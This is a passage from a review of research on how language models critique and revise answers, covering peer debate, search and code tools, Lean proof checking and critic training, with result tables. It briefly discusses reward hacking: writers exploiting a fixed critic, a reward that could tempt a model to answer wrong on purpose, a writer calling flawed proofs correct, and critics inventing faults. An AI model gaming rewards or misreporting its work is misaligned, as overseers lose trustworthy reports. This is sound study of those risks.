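- If it changes to a peer's answer only when it also sees the reasoning, the reasoning appears to have persuaded it.

The experiment on disputed questions produced 5,200 cases, one for each instance and question. This is how many fell into each group:

| Source of the change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
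|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reconsidering alone accounted for the most changes in answers. Without a condition in which models reconsider alone, researchers could easily mistake these changes for peer influence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

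Peers' reasoning led slightly more instances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. These categories are imperfect, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same questions three times, two responses to a question differed 22% of the time. Some apparent conformity or persuasion is therefore random variation.

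The raw counts also understate how helpful peer influence could be, because about half of the instances that kept a wrong answer when alone had no peer with the right one. Hao and colleagues therefore compared wrong instances that had at least one right peer with instances that were right to begin with, adjusting for how many peers supported the instance's first answer. When instances saw only their peers' answers, 33% of the wrong instances adopted a right answer and 24% of the right instances adopted a wrong one. When they also saw the reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%.

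So instances did favour right answers to some extent, which the urn model does not allow for. But seeing the reasoning raised both rates by about the same amount. It made instances more likely to change their answers without making them better at choosing when to.

The number of peers supporting an answer made a large difference. In a separate test, the researchers controlled how many of an instance's four peers had the right answer. The instance was right 6% of the time when none of them did, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three.

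#### Wrong arguments

Persuasion is useful only if good arguments persuade more than bad ones. Hao and colleagues tested how often bad arguments succeed by giving each model the right answer, presented as its own earlier answer, and then showing it a wrong answer from one peer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, in percent.

| What the peer presented | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
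|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and generic text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

A plausible wrong argument misled all three models more often than the answer alone did. Generic text misled GPT-4o but made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to switch. These rates are much higher than in an ordinary debate because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. The arguments were longer than the other texts, so length may explain part of their effect.

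#### Agreement after discussion

Agreement among models that answer separately is some evidence that they are right. Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence, since the models may have copied one another. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation task, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the error its members shared. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that model instances often adopted the most common answer even when they saw answers from only two peers.

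In peer review too, the models' scores moved closer together but not closer to the human scores after the models read one another's reviews, Newsroom America reports. In another test, nine models each decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read reviews by models, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some difference was expected because the conference had those human reviews when it made its decisions.

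Telling models to think independently does not solve the problem. Hao and colleagues predicted which instances were likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the most likely fifth a prompt that encouraged them to decide for themselves. Those instances adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not detectably change. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tried six remedies with the peer-review panels, including more varied models and instructions against conformity, and none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores. A system needs some sign of which answer is right to block the harmful changes and keep the useful ones, and the models' discussion does not reliably provide one.

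## What changes when an answer can be tested outside the model?

An outside test can catch errors that every model involved would miss, because it doesn't rely on those models to judge the answer. How much this helps depends on whether the test covers the error and whether the model that wrote the answer can use the result. Computer-checked proof is the strongest case because wrong proofs almost never pass, but someone still has to confirm that the computer checked the intended statement.

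Suppose a chemist asks for a new drug's molecular formula, and the writer gets it wrong because the formula hardly appeared in its training text. Rereading the answer won't supply the formula, and a critic trained on similar text probably doesn't have it either, but a chemical database does. Running a program helps for a slightly different reason. A critic could in principle work out the output from the code line by line, but models often make mistakes when they try. In the earlier formula for critics with a shared blind spot, a fixed share of errors remained no matter how many critics were added, but an outside test can catch those errors too.

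### Searching for a source

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had a model check its own answers with a search engine:

1. The model answers the question with a chain of thought.
2. It considers whether the answer is plausible and true, and writes a search query.
3. A program runs the query on Google and returns up to 400 characters from the top result.
4. The model writes a critique based on what it found, then a corrected answer.
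5. The loop ends after three rounds, or earlier if the answer stops changing.

To measure what the search contributed, they repeated the test with the same prompts but had the model make up the evidence from memory. The table shows ChatGPT's results on 500 questions from each of three sets. The scores measure how closely the words of each answer match those of the reference answer.

| Test | First answer | Vote among 10 answers | Critique without search | Critique with search |
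|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 81.3 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 47.0 | 46.1 | 52.9 |

Critique raised the average score by 7.7 points with the search engine and 2.3 without it. On TriviaQA, searching was hardly better than voting. The gain from search-based critique seems to come from more than just trying again, because when both methods could use the answer key, ChatGPT gave the exact answer 3.3 percentage points more often with search-based critique than when the researchers picked the best of several fresh answers.

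### Running code

Gou and colleagues also had ChatGPT solve maths problems by writing short programs, using a Python interpreter as the tool. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter's output and to 77.0% without it, so most of the gain didn't need the tool. Running a program for the cafeteria problem can show that it crashed or printed 29, but it can't show that the reasoning was wrong unless the expected answer, 9, is available for comparison.

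In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) used unit tests, which pair an input with the output a correct program should give. The model writes a program, and a computer runs it on the tests. The model then explains its code line by line, reads the test results and writes a new version. The model had up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs took three or fewer.

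One task was to translate 560 functions from C++ to Python, with ten tests for each. The other was MBPP, a set of 500 short Python problems with three tests each. The model saw only one of the three tests for each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task and model | First program | Revised after explaining the code | Revised after explaining the code and seeing test results |
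|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Codex | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| Translation, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| Translation, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 90.4 |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 80.4 |

The translation results make the method look better than it is, because the same tests were used to decide when to stop revising and to score the result. MBPP is a fairer benchmark, and giving the model a test result still added 4 to 6 points there. Details of the failure also helped. On translation, GPT-4 reached 80.9% when told only that its program was wrong, and 88.8% when also shown the test results.

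When no tests exist, a model can write its own, but the model's expected outputs may contain the same misunderstanding as its program. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) distinguishes between feedback available after a run, such as the output or an error message, and feedback on the program's intermediate states during the run. Intermediate states are useful here because the model can inspect them without first predicting the right output.

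### Tests that pass wrong programs

A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such programs among 20,375 submissions that had passed the official tests of AtCoder, a programming-contest site. For each of 106 problems, an AI coding agent read the problem and one correct solution, then wrote new test inputs. A submission counted as wrong only if the problem's rules allowed the input and the submission's output differed from the one that other accepted solutions agreed on.

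One agent exposed 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the submissions, and five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4%. The researchers rejected another 1,094 reported failures because the programs had failed only on inputs that the problem ruled out. A bad test can therefore make a correct program look wrong, and a writer might then break the program by trying to fix it.

Experts had written the official tests, and weaker tests let more wrong programs through. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of tests per problem grew. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of wrong programs with many different kinds of error, and even the best methods for generating tests automatically caught only about 60% of them. More reassuringly, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found that only four of 216 repairs that passed the tests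 but differed from the known correct version were wrong.

The odds rule for verifiers also applies to tests. If a set of tests passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, 2% of the programs that pass are wrong when the model writes a correct program 70% of the time, but 31% are wrong when it does so only 10% of the time. Passing the tests is therefore weaker evidence that a program is correct on problems the model rarely gets right.

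### Comparing with a reference value

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that picks out individual factual claims in a model's answer, such as molecular formulas, and looks them up in scientific databases. If a claim doesn't match, the program gives the model the database's value and prompts it to correct the claim. The researchers tested four models on 528 prompts about molecules and crystals.

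Among answers with a formula the program could read, the share with a wrong formula fell from 22% to 4%. Of the wrong formulas, 82% were detected, and the model corrected 97% of those, so about 80% of the wrong formulas were fixed. If the model didn't spoil any correct formulas, about 4.5% of the answers should still have a wrong one, which is close to the measured 4%.

The program was limited more by detecting errors than by repairing them. Across the kinds of claim, the repair rate stayed between 80% and 97%, while the detection rate ranged from 19% to 94%. The program did worst on formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), where it caught only 19% of the errors and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. It caught none of the 57 formation energies that Qwen3-235B got wrong.

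Polat and colleagues then added a second detector, which flagged a value if eight samples from the model disagreed about it. Detection of wrong formation energies rose to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and it supplied no reference value. When the models retried the flagged cases, they were right in only 46% of them. Self-critique without tools raised the error rate on formation energies from 31% to 38%.

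The benefit varied by model. Errors in formulas fell from 46% to 1% for Qwen3-235B and from 20% to 2% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve because it started at 1%, and Claude Sonnet 5's drop from 10% to 8% could be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and these errors went uncorrected because it wrote the formulas with subscript characters that the program couldn't read.

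A reference value can also be the wrong one to compare with. A simple version of the check flagged 116 band gaps (a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity) as errors. In 107 of these, the model had given the correct measured value, while the database held a calculated value, which tends to be lower. Accepting those corrections would have made the model's answers worse.

Correcting a fact doesn't guarantee a correct final answer either. On 52 tasks that used such facts, for example to calculate a molar mass from a formula, accuracy was 83% without the checks and 80% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose to 90% when the program also checked the calculated result.

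### Checking a formal proof

In mathematics, the test can cover the entire argument. A computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean. Ono and Zhang describe the usual arrangement in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026). Their system, AxiomProver, produces one file stating the problem and another containing the proof. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If a step fails, the error message shows where, and the model can try again.

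The proof checker Lean accepts almost no wrong proofs, so an accepted proof is almost certainly right, even after thousands of failed attempts. This makes long searches more worthwhile than they are with tests that let some wrong answers pass.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. He had produced it with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after checking four things:

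- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had reviewed it.
- The files compile without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
- The theorem at the end is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two separate tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The second check rules out a proof that assumes its conclusion as an extra axiom.

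Checking a proof in Lean doesn't help if the formal statement differs from the intended theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that Lean is flexible enough for someone to redefine the natural numbers and then prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, so if a theorem isn't in Mathlib, an expert has to read the statement to confirm that it means what the mathematician intended. The check also doesn't explain the proof, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

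Programs that come with a proof of correctness have the same weak point. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *VeriContest* (2026) tests specifications by pairing valid inputs with deliberately wrong outputs. A specification that accepts any of these outputs is incomplete and has to be revised.

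### Whether writers use correct feedback

Correct feedback helps only if the model that wrote the answer acts on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do so, using feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and, where one existed, a full solution. The feedback explained what was wrong without giving the answer away, and a filter masked the answer if it slipped out. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, had up to ten attempts at each question in nine tests. Only wrong answers went back for revision, so accuracy couldn't fall.

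Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, the best models ended 15 to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback, and on GPQA 3 to 8% below. Detailed feedback still helped a lot. With it, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

A model sorted the two Claude versions' remaining failures by cause, and people who checked a sample agreed with it 96% of the time. Depending on the test and the version, 63% to 100% of these failures occurred despite clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options already marked wrong, although they could have found the answer by elimination.

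Dongwei Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations, and none held up:

- Overconfidence. The probability that a model assigned to its first answer did not predict whether it would later correct it.
- Familiarity. Models were no more stubborn about people and things with many Wikipedia page views.
- Complexity. Questions that needed more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance.
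- Particular questions. Different models got stuck on different ones.

Making the output more random hardly helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped more, but still left a gap.

Some of this resistance may be inability. Even when the wrong step has been identified, the model still has to do it correctly, and on multiplication under unfamiliar rules no model passed 20% after ten attempts. This would also explain why the models in the chemistry study repaired 80% to 97% of detected errors, since their feedback contained the right value and they only had to copy it.

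#### Exact feedback on simple requirements

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used requirements that a program can check completely, so the accuracy of the feedback was not in doubt. Some tasks required an exact number of words, others required certain words in certain places, and others combined a set number of sentences with forbidden words or length limits. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, with details such as the number of words to cut. Nineteen models each attempted 480 tasks of each kind, with eight revisions per task.

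Average success ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. These averages include first drafts that already met the requirements, but they suggest that the strongest models now have little trouble using exact feedback on tasks like these.

Better first drafts don't fully explain the differences. When Llama 3.1 8B revised drafts by GLM-4 9B to an exact length, it succeeded 85.4% of the time, while GLM-4 succeeded with 8.3% of the same drafts. Model size doesn't explain the differences either. When asked to make a text anywhere from 10 words shorter to 20 words longer, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left its length unchanged.

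In 79% to 90% of failed attempts, depending on the kind of task, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. Among tasks still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition had much lower odds of being solved later, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target.

The earlier conversation might keep a model in such a loop, so Haitong Jiang and colleagues deleted it and left only the task, the latest draft and the feedback. In the main test, this made GLM-4 stop repeating itself on the next revision 49 percentage points more often, but its final success rose only from about 3% to 8%. Llama 3.1 8B's success rose from about 11% to 22%. With other models and tasks, deleting the conversation sometimes made repetition worse. Since Llama did so well with drafts that GLM-4 couldn't fix, passing a stuck draft to a better reviser looks more promising than having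 the same model try again without the conversation.

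## Can training make a better critic?

Training can make a model a much better critic, at least where a program can check the answers. After training, a model's critiques lead to more wrong answers being corrected and fewer right answers being made wrong. The evidence is weaker for essays and dialogue, because another model has to grade them. Training can also go wrong if critics learn to invent faults, or if the models writing the answers learn to satisfy the critic instead of solving the problem.

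### Grading a critique by the revision

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each critique, and critiques have no answer key. People can rate them, as they did for OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, but that is expensive. It is cheaper to have a writer revise the work using the critique and then check the revision.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea in a method called CTRL. Writer and critic both started as the 32-billion-parameter programming model Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic changed during training. Each critique contained an analysis of the program, suggestions and a verdict. The training used 18,820 programming problems and had four steps:

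1. The writer drafts a program, and a computer runs it on the problem's tests.
2. The model critiques the program with a hint based on the results. If the program passed, the hint encourages brief praise. If it failed completely, the hint suggests starting again. If it failed in part, the hint gives the error message and the failing test.
3. The researchers remove the hints and train the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and the program alone.
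4. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and the writer revises the program once for each. A critique earns 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

The reward is noisy, because a writer may fix a program despite a bad critique or fail despite a good one. CTRL therefore compares critiques of the same program with one another. If μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation, the training signal for critique i is

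Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ.

Suppose one of four critiques leads to a passing program. That critique gets a signal of +1.73, which makes similar critiques more likely, and the other three get −0.58. If all four revisions pass or all four fail, every signal is zero, so training concentrates on programs where the critique makes a difference.

### Results on programming contests

The table shows Qwen2.5-Coder's results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns give fixes and regressions as percentages of all problems.

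| Feedback | Solved | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Self-critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Self-critique with test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Critic after supervised training only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL, one critique | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, two critiques | 14.18 | 7.27 | 0.97 |
| CTRL, three critiques | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

One critique from the trained critic, which saw no test results, helped as much as a self-critique written with test results. Self-critique also gave the writer a second attempt, so that alone can't explain the trained critic's advantage. Supervised training produced more fixes than self-critique but also more regressions, and the two cancelled out.

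Training raised the keep rate from 77% to 89% and the fix rate from 2.5% to 5.1%. If the new rates held on all problems, the critic would stop helping once the writer's accuracy reached about 32%. But the rates vary with the problems. On MBPP+, an easier set where the writer started at 77.8% accuracy, the critic broke fewer than 2% of the working programs and accuracy rose by one percentage point.

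The trained critic also helped a stronger writer, GPT-4o, which solved 20.61% of the CodeContests problems alone, 23.03% after one critique and 25.45% after five rounds. After five rounds of critiquing its own solutions, GPT-4o still solved 20.61%, and after five rounds with the untrained Qwen critic, it solved 19.52%.

This advantage did not extend to LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o's score rose from 32.3% to 33.4% with the trained critic, but to 35.4% with the untrained one. When Qwen was the writer, revising with the trained critic raised the share of problems solved from 30.5% to 33.2%, but 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the first drafts. Xie and colleagues take the extra timeouts as a sign of more comprehensive solutions, but the slower code is still a drawback, because a program that runs out of time is no use to the person who asked for it.

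### Teaching verdicts and advice separately

CTRL's reinforcement learning improved the critic's advice much more than its verdicts. On CodeContests, supervised training raised the critic's average F1 score for verdicts from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.1, but added 3.4 points to the share of problems solved.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small critics on GSM8K with different rewards to find out why rewarding revisions does so little to improve verdicts. Critics rewarded for a correct revision, or for the change in correctness from draft to revision, became too cautious. The writer spoiled fewer right answers but fixed hardly any more wrong ones. The similar results are not surprising, because the second reward is the first minus the draft's score, so both rank critiques of the same draft identically.

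The next reward was 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for leaving a right one intact. This made the critics too aggressive, which led to more fixes but also put more right answers at risk. Under every reward, the critics got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

Critique-RL therefore starts by training the verdict alone. The critic earns 1 if its verdict on the draft matches the answer key. The next stage adds a reward for the revision:

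reward = (1 if the revision is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict is right).

A penalty also keeps the critic close to the version from the first stage. The table shows accuracy after one critique, with Qwen2.5-3B in both roles. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
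| None | 36.9 | 66.0 | 50.0 | – |
| Supervised training | 44.2 | 69.1 | 46.5 | 66.5 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 70.6 | 53.5 | 69.3 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 75.9 | 56.7 | 82.8 |

Removing the separate first stage lowered accuracy on MATH by only a point, to 47.6%. Keeping both stages but dropping the verdict reward and the penalty from the second lowered it to 47.3%, and removing the second stage lowered it to 45.9%. The full method also used computation better than plain voting. Each critiqued and revised answer takes three model calls, and a vote among such answers did better than a vote among three times as many unrevised ones.

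Two other projects support training on more than one signal. For sarcasm detection, *ProCrit* (2026) rewards both accurate scores and advice that improves the revision. This discourages generic comments, because advice that doesn't improve the revision earns no reward. *Critique to Verify* (2025) argues that right-or-wrong labels do not teach a verifier why a solution fails, and adds critiques that point out the errors.

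### Training a model to correct itself

A single model can also learn to revise its own answers. The obvious way is to train it to imitate examples of successful corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests this on Gemini 1.5 Flash and introduces an alternative, SCoRe. The model answered each of 500 MATH problems, then answered again after being told to correct any error. The figures are percentages of all problems.

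| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the model learned a simple habit. Examples that always began with a wrong answer did not teach it when to leave an answer alone, and adding pairs in which both answers were right led it to stop correcting anything. Second, training changes the mistakes a model makes, but the examples still contain its old ones. During training on paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones.

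Reinforcement learning avoids outdated examples because the model trains on its current mistakes. But ordinary reinforcement learning also taught models to leave their answers unchanged. On the training problems, a model can get just as much reward by improving its first answer and repeating it as by learning to correct errors.

SCoRe discourages this habit in two stages. It first rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. To earn more, the model has to improve between the two. Both answers then earn rewards, with a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

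r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁).

Two right answers earn a reward of 2, correcting a wrong first answer earns 1 + α, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns 1 − α. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, which rewards a correction more than two right answers. In principle, the model could then gain by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. The MATH results showed no sign of this, as first answers were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the α bonus.

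In the reported results, SCoRe changed the effect of a second attempt on accuracy from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone, and the share it kept rose from 70% to 98%. In programming it also learned to fix errors. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the second attempt raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, fixing wrong answers on 15.2% of problems and breaking right ones on 3.0%.

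Combining revision with voting also worked better than voting alone at matched compute. With 32 solutions per problem, voting added 7.4 points when all the solutions were fresh and 10.5 when half were revisions of the other half. The training covered only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, trained models to check their own solutions without a separate instruction. The model alternates between solutions and checks within a single response and stops when it judges a solution correct. Training rewards both correct solutions and correct judgments. This method raised accuracy on MATH500 by 8.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.6 points for Llama-3.1-70B, though some of the gain may come from better first solutions rather than from the checks.

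### Reflection in reasoning models

Reasoning models already check their work, but many of their checks change nothing. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to make these checks more useful. They first had each model critique its own solutions, kept the critiques that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. They then trained two of the models further, using reinforcement learning that rewarded both right answers and good reflection. A stronger model such as GPT-4o scored the reflection from 0 to 10 on whether it was true, constructive, specific, thorough and informative. A reflection that faulted a correct step or approved a wrong one could score at most 2.

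Across four tests of mathematics and science, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 58.5% before training, 61.7% after the first stage and 65.1% after the second. When trained on its own correct solutions instead of critiques, the model averaged 59.1%.

It is harder to tell whether the reflection itself improved. Wang and colleagues measure this by calculating what share of the phrases that signal reflection appear in correct responses. That share rises whenever a model gets more answers right, even if its reflections contribute nothing.

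A test of the model as a critic is more informative. Another model had answered 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions correctly. After the reasoning model corrected its answers, the number of right answers was:

- 6 before training, with one fix and two regressions;
- 10 after the first stage, with four fixes and one regression;
- 15 after the second stage, with nine fixes and one regression.

But the fully trained model still solved more of these questions alone (63%) than by correcting someone else's answers (50%). Before training, it solved 56% alone and 20% as a critic, so training narrowed the gap but did not close it. The model's weaker performance as a critic resembles Zhang and Shrestha's finding that critics tend to follow the answer they have read.

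### A proof verifier that is itself checked

All of these methods need tests or an answer key, and a proof written in ordinary language has neither. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to replace the answer key. The verifier lists a proof's faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and training rewarded the verifier more the closer its scores were to theirs.

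That reward didn't penalize invented faults. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because step 3 has a gap. A verifier that misses the gap, objects to a sound step 5 and scores the proof 0.5 still gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier helped set the reward and produced these ratings, so the true improvement may be smaller.

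A critic can start inventing faults even without further training. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 praised a sound business argument for rejecting a false choice. When given a saved note from an earlier conversation in which a student had asked for brutal critique, the model called the same move a straw man. It asserted a flaw in none of ten cases without a note and in all ten with one. A reward for finding faults could plausibly have a similar effect, which is a reason to include sound work in a critic's training and penalise false alarms.

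The verifier's score then served as the reward for a writer. When the writer had to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The final reward therefore included the self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × agreement with the verifier × quality of the self-assessment.

A writer that presents a fatally flawed proof as perfect earns nothing, while one that accurately describes the flaws earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

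The final model both wrote and checked proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the model's own checking.

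### Tasks without a right answer

There is no answer key for a summary or a story either, but a judge model can say whether the revision is better than the draft. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained critics this way for dialogue, summaries, questions, maths and code. Their method, RCO, samples five revisions for each critique and compares each one with the draft twice, in both orders. The critique's reward is

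(revisions preferred + ½ × ties) / comparisons.

The table shows results with Llama-3-8B as the critic. The preference score uses the same formula, multiplied by 100, with GPT-4 as the judge, so a score of 50 would mean no improvement. The second row shows the writers' results when they revised without a critique.

| Feedback | Preference score, all five tasks | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | – | 42.1 |
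| None, revised anyway | 72.6 | 54.4 |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| Critic trained on ratings of its critiques | 72.9 | 60.8 |
| RCO | 84.3 | 71.0 |
| Untrained Llama-3-70B | 82.2 | 76.1 |

Much of the preference for revisions came from simply making a second attempt, but RCO added almost 12 points. The critic in the fourth row was trained with a judge that compared critiques without seeing the revisions, and it did no better overall than no critique. The critiques people prefer may not be the most useful for revision. For dialogue, people preferred that critic's critiques to RCO's by 42.5% to 25.0%, but across all five tasks they preferred the revisions based on RCO's critiques by 47.5% to 27.0%.

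#### Critics matched to a writer

How useful a critique is also depends on the model that follows it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, gave the same critiques to larger and smaller writer models, and the larger ones followed them more closely and improved more. A larger critic produced critiques that a judge rated higher, but on average the revisions hardly improved.

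They therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for one particular writer, Qwen3-8B. A judge read the task, draft, critique and revision together. It scored whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. This avoids rewarding a critique for an improvement the writer would have made anyway. On WritingBench, where the first drafts averaged 72.33, the revisions gained:

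| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| No critique, revised anyway | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | 1.49 |
| Critic rewarded only for better revisions | 2.11 |
| Trained critic | 2.78 |

About a third of the trained critic's gain could therefore come from revising again, and the rest needed advice about that particular text.

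To test whether a critic should be trained for the writer it advises, Kim and colleagues also trained critics for other writers and used each critic's advice to produce training data for Qwen3-8B. The critics trained for other writers provided most of the benefit of the matched critic. The matched critic raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for a critic trained for Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for one trained for Llama-3.2-3B.

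These experiments show that the gains extend to tasks without automatic grading. But they rely on a model to judge the writing, which is less reliable than a set of tests. People agreed with the model in a small blind comparison of 50 texts. They preferred the writer trained with the matched critic's advice 35 times, and the one trained with the larger critic's advice 7 times.

### Writers that learn to please the critic

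If a writer trains against a fixed critic, faults that the critic misses do not lower the writer's score. The writer may then produce work with more of those faults, and its scores will rise even if the work does not improve.

The evidence that this happens to writers trained against critics is indirect. Shao and colleagues found that as their writer improved, it produced proofs with faults that the verifier might miss in a single check. They checked those proofs many times, used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults, and retrained the verifier on the results. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Their findings show that the verifier needed updating, but the reason could be that the proofs were harder, rather than that the writer had exploited a weakness. A direct test would compare the verifier's scores with those of independent experts throughout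 training.

Updating the critic has helped in other settings too. When Kim and colleagues alternated between training the critic and the writer, the writer scored 76.72 on WritingBench, compared with 75.96 when they trained the critic only once. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent that carries out tasks in simulated environments. Second attempts with the critic's advice did better than retries without it on the same budget, and the relative advantage was larger late in training.

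A writer can also satisfy a critic by accepting a wrong objection. *ReCrit* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure. It bases the reward on whether each answer was right before and after the criticism, and focuses training on the writer's response to the criticism rather than on its first answer.

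## Does model critique help people find errors?

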